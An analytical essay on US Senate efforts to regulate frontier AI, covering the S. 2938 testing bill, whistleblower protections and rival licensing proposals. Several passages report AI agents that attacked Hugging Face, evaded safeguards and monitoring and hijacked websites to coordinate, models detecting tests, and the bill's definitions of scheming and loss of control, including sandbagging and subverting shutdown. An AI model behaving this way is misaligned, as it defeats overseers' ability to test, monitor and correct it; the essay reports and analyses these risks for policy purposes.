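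Harris attached quotations from about ten executives, including Altman, asking for regulation, but he warned that "they often do not want that regulation". While working on California bills, he had seen lobbyists persuade legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which made a requirement voluntary. In 2025 Altman turned against compulsory vetting, which was consistent with Harris's warning.

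Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped the text of a bill would be available "very, very shortly". It took about another year.

### The whistleblower bill of 2025

In May 2025, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Judiciary Committee's new Republican chair, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Coons was one of its supporters. The bill would protect people who develop or use AI even if they have signed non-disclosure agreements, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). It would also cover reports of a substantial danger to public safety that breaks no existing law, the gap Toner had described. It would do less about Mitchell's objection, since an employee would still have to show that the company had retaliated.

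Congress had not passed the bill by mid-September 2026. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations sent a letter to the Senate's leaders. They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in asking for binding safety standards, but listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserved attention. California had passed a narrower law in 2025, which protects employees of large AI developers who work on the most serious risks.

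### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, were racing towards superhuman AI and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*). More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

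Two current Anthropic employees supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams. Samuel Marks said developers who feared this continued partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible competitors would otherwise develop the technology first. The day before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for rapid progress in AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

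The public reaction was much larger than in 2024, but Coxon had less to report than Saunders. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety, but he feared that competition would force it to do so later. His main observation was that models could detect when people were testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, the outside tests Saunders had requested would be harder to trust, because a model might behave better during a test than after release.

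Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are advertising. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and he argued that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but telling 100 million people that both companies were endangering their lives seems unlikely to have increased its value.

Hubinger and Marks spoke under their own names while still employed, but they were giving opinions about the future, and Anthropic's leaders had said similar things. An employee who revealed an unfixed security flaw or a skipped test would take a much greater risk, so AI workers may still need special protection to give a regulator the information it would most need.

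On 9 September 2026, Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He cited new evidence that they had tried to evade OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring on a larger scale than the company had disclosed, and had hijacked public websites to coordinate (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. If those reports were right, the company still decided how much outsiders could check, two years after Saunders and Toner had asked Congress to change that.

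The following week, Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their testing bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

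## The change from a licence to compulsory federal testing

On 29 September 2025, just over two years after publishing their framework, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would make the developers of very large models take part in an Energy Department testing programme. It would not require anyone to hold a licence, and licensing appears in it only as a subject on which the department would have to make recommendations. The two senators wanted a vote on the bill in September 2026.

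### Why no bill followed in 2023 or 2024

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Schumer opened his own separate forums five days after the framework came out, and senators had little reason to commit to a licence before they knew what the majority leader wanted. Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024, leaving the drafting of bills to the committees and not proposing a licensing agency. In the meantime, President Biden had signed an executive order that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. This was closer to registration than to a licence, but it probably eased some of the pressure on Congress to legislate.

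A licensing bill was also likely to go to the Commerce Committee, as S. 2938 later did, rather than to the panel Blumenthal chaired. Other senators showed that such a bill could be drafted. In 2024 they introduced S. 5616, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power, but it did not pass either.

In September 2024, seven weeks before the election, Blumenthal told the former insiders that the text of a bill was close. Republicans then won the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licences with a later one in which the federal government worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI. When S. 2938 appeared, FedScoop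 noted that the senators were proposing federal tests just as Trump was moving away from Biden's emphasis on safety.

Hawley, now in the majority party, was the lead sponsor. A testing programme inside an existing department was easier to propose to a Republican Senate than a new licensing regulator. There was also a technical argument for testing. Altman's letter of June 2023 had shown that nobody could yet name the results that should stop a release, and a year or two of government testing might help to identify them.

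### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The framework had left "sophisticated" undefined. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) replaces the term with a compute threshold, covering any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same number Biden's order had used.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate whether it crosses the line. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into making a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and only those active parameters count in the estimate. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

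6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

The bill only just covers that model. With 16 trillion tokens, its training would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the developer would have no duties under the bill, though using 6% less data would hardly make the model safer. Developers close to the threshold could avoid those duties by stopping training early.

S. 2938's testing requirement would probably not have covered GPT-4, the framework's only example of a model that should need a licence. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's 10^26 threshold. The bill also leaves out most of the framework's second category, models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, because few of them come anywhere near that threshold.

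The threshold would cover many more models as companies spent more on training, but it would also miss a growing number of capable ones. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency each year, the rate Amodei estimated in 2023, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using half the computing power after one year and less than 1% of it after seven, the length of the testing programme.

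The bill makes the number difficult to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, so correcting an outdated number would be about as hard as passing a new law. Blumenthal and Hawley may have wanted to stop an agency from quietly expanding its own authority, but the rule can keep up with the technology only if Congress acts each time.

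### What developers would have to hand over

The duties apply to any person who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system, and they begin once that person takes steps to start a training run. A university laboratory would therefore have the same duties as a company, and so would someone who substantially retrained an open-weight model above the threshold, two cases that the framework left open.

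Each developer would have to take part in the programme and supply whatever the Secretary needed to run it, including the system's code, training data, weights (the trained parameters) and details of its architecture and training. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, described this as a duty to submit product information before deployment. But the bill requires the material only "on request", so a developer would not have to send anything unless the department asked.

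A request under the bill could include a model's weights, which goes much further than the framework, since that called only for information about models. With the weights, government testers could run a model without the company watching, retrain it to reveal capabilities hidden by its safeguards, and check whether the company had sent them the version it planned to sell. Their copy would also be a target for foreign intelligence services, and the bill sets no security standard for storing it.

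That may be one reason for choosing the Energy Department. It runs the national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons, and has supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. Unlike the framework, the bill calls for classified testing, which would give companies a channel for sharing results like those of Anthropic's biology study with the government.

### The deployment ban and the fine

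No one could deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. To deploy means to release it, sell it or give anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. The definition explicitly includes open-source releases, which the framework never mentioned. A developer would therefore have to deal with the Energy Department before publishing weights that nobody could later recall.

The ban would not cover a model that a company used only on its own computers, because that would not count as deployment. The company would still have to take part in testing, because that duty applies to developers whether or not they release the system. This is better than the framework, whose testing condition applied only before deployment. But the Energy Department could not make a company stop using a dangerous model internally, even one that was writing the code for its successor.

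Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, which is small compared with a large developer's income. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, or about $137 million a day. The minimum fine would be 0.73% of that. A company that ignored the law for a whole year would owe $365 million at the minimum rate, and a month's head start on a competitor could easily be worth more.

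The bill sets no maximum, so the penalty could be much higher, but it gives no guidance on when to go above the minimum. A large company would have other reasons to obey, since its lawyers, customers and investors would object to an open breach of federal law. The same minimum would ruin a small company. A start-up that retrained someone else's open-weight model and had $20 million in the bank could pay the minimum penalty for 20 days.

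### A test that no model can fail

If the Energy Department's testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the department would have to give the developer a formal report identifying the risks and develop recommendations for containing them. The developer could then release the model the same day, provided it had taken part in the programme and sent everything the Secretary asked for.

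S. 2938 does not allow the Secretary to block a release because of a bad test result. It bars only developers who refuse to take part in testing from releasing their systems. Because the bill requires testing but not approval, it is even further from a licence.

A damning report would itself put some pressure on a company, because executives would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known. Victims, though, might struggle to obtain a classified document for a lawsuit. The government could also use another law, as it did with export controls in June 2026. But Saunders had asked lawmakers to decide in advance what a dangerous result would require, and S. 2938 does not specify this.

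The bill might still delay releases unintentionally, because it doesn't define what taking part involves. If sending in the weights is enough to comply, testing need not delay a release. If the developer has to wait for the tests to finish, a slow department could keep a model off the market for months without ever refusing it. The bill sets no deadline for the testers, and *Review* (2025), from the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, despite Blumenthal's warning in May 2023 about agencies without resources.

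The same blog accepted that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory oversight, but called its compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. The description is fair, but the prediction is a guess about future Congresses, since the department could not impose a standard, or even raise its own threshold, without another vote. Supporters of licensing might still hope the prediction is right, because adding a pass mark to a working test programme is easier than building a new licensing agency.

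### Loss of control and scheming

The programme's testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, scheming, the risk that an adversary will turn the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, as well as attempts at any of these. The framework that followed the July 2023 hearing did not mention AI escaping control, so the bill is much closer to what Bengio and Russell had come to talk about. The bill also keeps Blumenthal's earlier concern about jobs, though it's hard to see how a laboratory could test one model for its effect on the labour market.

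The framework had made incident reporting a condition of the licence. S. 2938 defines an incident but doesn't require anyone to report one. The department could ask a developer for information about a system's behaviour, but it would first have to suspect an incident.

The definition of loss of control has seven alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one:

- it acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
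- it deviates from rules its designers or operators set;
- it changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- it operates beyond its intended scope;
- it pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend;
- it subverts oversight or shutdown;
- it otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last of these requires harm, and none requires that people be unable to stop the system. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French has acted contrary to its instructions. If testers counted every such case, they would find loss of control in every model they examined, and the figures would be useless for identifying a model that had disabled its own off switch.

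This matters less in S. 2938 than it would in a licensing law, because the bill sets no penalty for an incident. The testers could separate trivial failures from serious ones and publish sensible categories. But if Congress later copied the definition into a licensing law, a regulator would have grounds to refuse any model it disliked.

Scheming is narrower and covers only behaviour that deceives the people who designed or operate the system, for example by hiding what it can do or trying to get around oversight. A model that deliberately does badly on a dangerous-capability test is scheming, but one that helps its operator defraud pensioners is not, because it isn't deceiving the operator.

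Such a model would also try to fool the Energy Department, and Coxon's warning about models that detect tests applies to federal tests too. The bill requires testers to match or exceed the methods attackers are likely to use to get around safeguards, which would help them find what a model can be made to do. It also calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible. If that means the testers won't know whose model they have, it protects against favouritism but not against a model that detects the test. Access to the weights is more promising, because researchers can look for signs of deception inside the model as well as in its answers.

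### The plan due after 360 days

The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme and 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which it would then update every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. It would also have to advise whether the country needs a new office, a new agency or more money, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The bill thus leaves most of the first part of the framework, including licensing, for the Secretary of Energy to work out in the plan.

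The Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted an independent oversight body in 2023. Under a president sceptical of licensing, the Secretary could use the licensing chapter to argue against it. Congress would still receive the test data and could draw its own conclusions, but it would have to pass another law before any developer needed a licence.

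The bill goes well beyond licensing in its treatment of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could get around human control. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". This is only an option for a report, but it is striking in a bill with a Republican lead sponsor, and no witness at the hearings on licensing had proposed that the government take over the companies.

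If Congress had passed S. 2938 on the day the senators introduced it, the testing programme would have been due by 28 December 2025 and the plan by 24 September 2026. Federal testers could have started work almost seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duty to take part has no end date of its own, but companies could not take part in a programme that no longer existed, so the deployment ban would presumably lapse too. An expiry date makes it easier for doubtful senators to vote yes, but it also encourages companies to wait for the programme to end.

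| | Framework (September 2023) | S. 2938 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies developing "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations | Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 training operations |
| Trigger | Developing such a model; no numerical threshold | Steps to start a training run, for the duty to take part; release outside the developer's custody, for the ban |
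| Regulator | A new independent oversight body | A programme inside the Energy Department |
| Power to block | Implied by the word "licensing" but never stated | Only against developers who don't take part or withhold information |
| Liability | Enforcement by the oversight body, a private right of action and no Section 230 protection for AI | Fines of at least $1 million a day; no new right to sue |
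| Internal use | The developer would register, but the testing condition applied only before deployment | The duty to take part applies; the deployment ban does not |

### The letter of September 2026

As of June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee. Cruz, who chaired the committee when the bill arrived, had blocked the senators' Section 230 bill in 2023, partly because the committee had not considered it.

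In September, Blumenthal and Hawley asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote, in a letter that Solender quoted, that incidents involving swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc agents could cause, and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough." The break-in at Hugging Face was good evidence for the claim about evaluations, because it happened during a company's own evaluation. It was weaker evidence for the bill's main sanction, a ban that would not have applied to these agents because they had not been deployed. Federal testers might have noticed the behaviour first, assuming the model was above the threshold, but they might also have had the same accident.

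Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. So even an unexpected win in the Senate would have produced no law for months.

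Trump's objection was broader. In the post where he dismissed an AI takeover as a hoax, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Durbin had found the companies' pleas for regulation just as strange in May 2023, but had not concluded that the danger was invented. Trump also claimed that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. His opposition mattered more than Johnson's in one respect, because he could veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

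A separate group of senators was working on a stronger bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models, which S. 2938 lacks. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. It is unclear whether Blumenthal took part in these talks. His public work that month was on S. 2938 and his questions to OpenAI, while Hawley sought a subcommittee investigation of the company.

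Advocates of regulation were wary of that bargain. In their letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. S. 2938 leaves state laws in place and makes testing compulsory, but it contains no safety standard, so it would not have met their main demand.

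### Three stronger proposals

By early December 2026 the most ambitious proposals came from other members of Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

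The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version in the House in July 2026, seven weeks after an earlier discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that speed approvingly. The first version set duties based on the developer's size, including risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

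The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license outside auditors rather than AI developers. The auditors would assess whether the largest developers' safety plans and practices are adequate. Toner had recommended almost exactly this arrangement to Blumenthal's subcommittee two years earlier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licences and could make rules for revoking them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticised the bill for establishing this important post in a single line of its definitions. Blumenthal's framework did not say who would lead its oversight body.

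Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the July bill's maximum was the same as the minimum in S. 2938. Companies could have released a model without permission, but the bill would have let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's work in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. S. 2938 has no equivalent emergency power.

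Obernolte wanted uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. By December, Obernolte was not formally supporting it. Hashim and colleagues found no binding federal safety standards in it.

The SAFE AI Act would set such standards. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This would close a gap in S. 2938, which lets a company keep using a model its testers found alarming as long as no one else can use it.

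It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, make companies limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities or the resources used to develop them. The office could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. None of the proposals at Blumenthal's 2023 hearings dealt with AI systems building their own successors, though Amodei called for a similar power in November 2026. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. This would restore a part of the framework that S. 2938 had dropped.

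The proposal's weakness is that most of its provisions would not begin for 18 months, although its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. It was also still a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said the sponsors were seeking comments from experts and working with the committees responsible. Blumenthal had said much the same about his framework in 2023, but these sponsors had at least written legal text by December.

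The MONITOR Act would revive licensing by requiring developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was introducing it in the Senate on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues called the approval requirement a full licensing regime and thought it would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

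The MONITOR Act's licence is narrower in one respect than the one Altman described to Kennedy in May 2023, which would have covered development as well as release. Approving each model before release is closer to Smith's comparison with aircraft certification. But the Act is much firmer than the framework, which used the word "licensing" without forbidding an unlicensed release. Under S. 2938, the developer of a model that can guide a novice through making a virus would receive a report, while the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the government approved it.

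Schiff had reached his position in a similar way to Blumenthal. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he listed social media among the failures of letting technology companies regulate themselves. But he had no Republican partner, as Blumenthal had in Hawley. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. The licence had begun as a bipartisan idea in 2023 and had come back as a Democratic one.

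The elections may have made that less of a handicap. Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to take over Congress in January 2027, which would put Maria Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee. In October she set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other AI harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Trump could still veto bills, and most would still need 60 votes in the Senate. Bills that have not passed die when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so Blumenthal and Hawley will have to reintroduce S. 2938 if they still want it. They could add a pass mark when they do.

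## How consumer protection shaped Blumenthal's approach to catastrophic risk

By the time Altman asked the subcommittee for licensing, Blumenthal had spent more than 30 years suing companies or questioning them in public. At the September 2024 hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, he said enforcement was "absolutely key" for him as a former federal prosecutor and state attorney general. His record explains much of how he investigated AI companies and wanted to hold them to the law, but much less of why he came to support licences or an agency that would study defences against AI that had escaped control.

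### Tobacco, Microsoft and websites used by teenagers

As Connecticut's attorney general, Blumenthal was among the leaders of the states' lawsuits against the tobacco industry. Connecticut sued in 1996, arguing that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking and should repay what Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, had spent on smokers' illnesses. Smokers who sued had to answer the argument that they had chosen to smoke, which did not apply to a state. A state could also add up its costs across thousands of patients without tracing each illness to a brand of cigarette.

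In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. The payments, including those to four states that had settled earlier, came to about $246 billion over 25 years, and Connecticut's share was an estimated $3.6 billion. The settlement also restricted advertising and required the companies to publish internal documents. In 2007 Blumenthal sued R.J. Reynolds over a Camel advertisement in Rolling Stone, which he said broke the settlement's ban on cartoons. The company paid Connecticut $150,000 and ended the campaign. The sum was trivial for the company, but Blumenthal could act at once because the companies had agreed to terms that courts would still enforce nine years later.

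Connecticut also joined 19 other states and the District of Columbia in May 1998 in accusing Microsoft of abusing its monopoly. The case, which soon merged with a federal one, concerned Windows 98 and the Internet Explorer browser. A judge ordered the company's break-up in 2000. An appeals court overturned that order but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, and the Bush administration then settled. Blumenthal and eight other attorneys general continued the case, seeking stronger remedies that included a version of Windows without Microsoft's other software built in, but in November 2002 the court largely kept to the federal terms.

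His work on children's safety online was closer to what he later did in the Senate. In January 2008 the social network MySpace agreed with 49 states to make its site safer for teenagers, after a campaign that Blumenthal led with Roy Cooper of North Carolina. A year later Blumenthal subpoenaed the company, and it disclosed that it had removed about 90,000 registered sex offenders, many more than it had previously acknowledged.

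In November 2008, the classified ads site Craigslist promised 40 attorneys general that it would require people advertising "erotic services" to give a phone number and pay by credit card. The following year it replaced that section with one called "adult services", but Blumenthal and others said the prostitution ads continued there. He subpoenaed the company in May 2010, and it closed the section in the United States that September.

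### Frances Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

By 2021 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection. "I sued Big Tobacco and I know how the movie ends," he said at one of its hearings that year, according to the subcommittee's *Toxic Marketing Claims and Their Dangers*.

He soon applied the comparison to Facebook. His staff created an Instagram account for an invented 13-year-old girl and used it to follow some accounts about extreme dieting. Instagram, which Facebook owned, began recommending more accounts that promoted eating disorders and self-harm. Frances Haugen testified on 5 October 2021. A former Facebook employee, she had leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

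Blumenthal called the accusation that Facebook knew its product hurt children a "Big Tobacco moment" and said it reminded him of pursuing tobacco companies as attorney general, The Washington Times (2021) reported. *Blumenthal Questions Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen*, published by his Senate office, shows that he asked her to confirm that the documents contained recommendations as well as findings, and that Facebook had repeatedly rejected those recommendations. Haugen said the company chose growth even when a safety measure would have reduced user sessions by 0.1%. This was a prosecutor's line of questioning, because a company can't easily claim it was unaware of a problem when its own staff have proposed a remedy.

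Stanton Glantz, who had studied the tobacco industry's internal documents for 27 years, agreed with comparing Facebook to Big Tobacco. In *Facebook IS like Big Tobacco* (Glantz, 2021), he wrote that Facebook needed children to keep its customer base growing, and denied recruiting them while knowing that hundreds of thousands used its apps. Blumenthal was more cautious about the comparison. According to DoingItLocal, he said at a later hearing that Big Tech was "not irredeemably bad", unlike tobacco, which can kill customers who use it exactly as the manufacturer intended.

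The Benton Institute's *Facebook Hearing* noted that Haugen's testimony united Republicans and Democrats. In February 2022, Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require social media platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, in the words of MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and the sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

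The House then wrote its own version. In June 2026 Blumenthal called a revised draft "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The House passed its package anyway, by 267 votes to 117. The package left out the duty of care that senators considered essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's bill and sent it to the Senate floor, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

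The bill had not become law by late 2026. In mid-November, senators hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass a different measure, which would let more victims of child abuse sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

### What carried over into the AI hearings

Blumenthal himself stated some of the connections between this record and his work on AI. Others rest only on a resemblance.

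| Method | Earlier use | Counterpart in his AI work | Basis for the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders and internal documents | Tobacco companies' files; Haugen's leaked research | The September 2024 hearing with former employees | Inferred |
| Disclosure | Publication of tobacco documents; MySpace's figures on sex offenders | Safety information for users, data for researchers and a public incident database | Inferred; Blumenthal cited food labels instead |
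| Liability | Repayment of Medicaid costs | A private right of action and no Section 230 protection for AI | Blumenthal cited social media, not tobacco |
| State enforcement | His cases as attorney general | Possible concurrent powers for state attorneys general | Stated by Blumenthal |
| Distrust of voluntary promises | Craigslist and Facebook | Demands for binding law after the White House commitments | Stated for social media; inferred for Craigslist |

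The influence of consumer protection is clearest in Blumenthal's support for state enforcement, which he told the September 2023 hearing he valued as a former attorney general. He had watched the federal government settle with Microsoft on terms he thought too weak, which gave him reason to want states as a second enforcer. At the hearing, he also complained that the Federal Election Commission had often been "a lot less than fully effective", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He concluded that a new AI body would need strong powers, enough resources and "the will to act".

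Blumenthal's ideas about disclosure drew on food labeling as much as on litigation. In May 2023 he suggested scorecards and "nutrition labels" for AI, and asked Altman whether independent laboratories should produce them. He gave the example of a federal test that scores the accuracy of face recognition software. Altman and Marcus both liked the idea, but Marcus said a useful label depended on knowing what data had gone into a model, since a model may score well on a question just because the answer was in its training data. The proposal treats AI safety as something buyers can compare, which makes sense for a chatbot's accuracy on drug interactions, an example Blumenthal mentioned.

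Blumenthal kept the language of consumer protection when the subject turned to catastrophic risk. His office's announcement, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, said the September 2024 hearing would explore "guardrails to protect consumers". Toner, a witness, told the senators that many people at the leading companies thought human-level AI could at worst lead to "literal human extinction".

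At that hearing, as at Haugen's, Blumenthal put former employees under oath to contradict what their companies had told the public. But his opening statement in 2024 did not mention Haugen, so the connection is an inference. He also did not mention tobacco in his opening statements in May 2023, September 2023 or September 2024. He cited the history of social media, particularly the Kids Online Safety Act, and in 2024 he hoped that AI bills could win the same overwhelming support as that act.

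Blumenthal's consumer protection record explains his distrust of voluntary promises less well. At the first hearing, in May 2023, he told AI companies that they didn't have to wait for Congress and said he hoped they would voluntarily take the kind of action that many social media platforms had not. Ten weeks later, after the White House had announced companies' voluntary commitments, he wanted "real laws, enforceable laws" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). By September 2024 he was telling colleagues not to trust big technology companies. If his experience with Craigslist and Facebook had already made him distrust such promises, he would probably have been more suspicious at the first hearing.

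### Hawley, the committee and regret over social media

Much of this could have happened under a chair with a different career. Hawley said in September 2023 that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world". Marcus told the first hearing that "we acted too slowly with social media", and Smith, whose company the rules would cover, asked the senators to learn from the same experience. Regret over social media explains why people with such different interests wanted to act early, but they disagreed about what to do. Kennedy wanted labels on AI-made content, Graham wanted a licensing agency, and Hawley at first wanted lawsuits.

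Hawley's preference for lawsuits probably shaped the framework's liability section, and he still favors them. On 16 November 2026 he and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about children harmed online into private arbitration, where a paid arbitrator decides instead of a court. At a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox the next day, Hawley said, "They slam the courthouse door shut in their faces." Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the senators that a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration was "a right in name only", Mollenkamp reported. The framework's private right of action has the same gap, since an AI company could put an arbitration clause in its terms of use.

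Blumenthal already favoured liability without Hawley's persuasion. In his opening statement in May 2023, he said that making companies responsible for the consequences of their business decisions could be "the most powerful tool of all", according to Hendrix. Both senators had been state attorneys general, and both wanted injured people to be able to go to court. But Hawley at first expected a new agency to serve the industry, while Blumenthal worried more that it would lack money and scientists. Experience as an attorney general may therefore lead senators to favour enforcement without reliably leading them to support licensing.

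The Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction is a poor explanation for Blumenthal's approach. The committee deals with courts and civil rights, so a subcommittee there would naturally think about lawsuits and discrimination. But Blumenthal brought his method with him from the Commerce Committee, where he had questioned an insider about internal documents in 2021 while chairing a subcommittee. Jurisdiction explains the licence even less well, because a bill creating a new technology regulator was likely to go to Commerce.

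### Where the licence came from

The order of events suggests that witnesses influenced Blumenthal's approach to catastrophic risk more than consumer protection did. He came to the May 2023 hearing with proposals for testing, labels, limits on use and liability, all familiar consumer protection tools. Altman then proposed licensing, and in July Blumenthal put it first on his own list. His main worry shifted from jobs to AI escaping control only after he had read the July witnesses' statements.

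State attorneys general usually act after a company has sold something harmful or deceived someone, and none of Blumenthal's best-known cases in that office had involved permission to sell a product. But he also knew about consumer protection in which a regulator checks a product before it is sold. In September 2023, he told colleagues who thought existing laws were enough that rules for airlines and drugs had not removed the need for specific rules on medical devices and cars. His habit of making such comparisons may have made Altman's licensing idea easy for him to accept, but this is an inference, and Graham accepted the idea faster by thinking about nuclear power.

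Blumenthal's record has even less precedent for research on countermeasures. The closest is an anti-smoking foundation that the tobacco companies had to fund under the 1998 settlement. It studied and discouraged a harm that everyone could already see, whereas Blumenthal's proposed agency would have studied how to stop a kind of AI system that did not yet exist. Bengio is a much more likely source for the idea, because he asked for research on defences against rogue AI in his written testimony for the same hearing.

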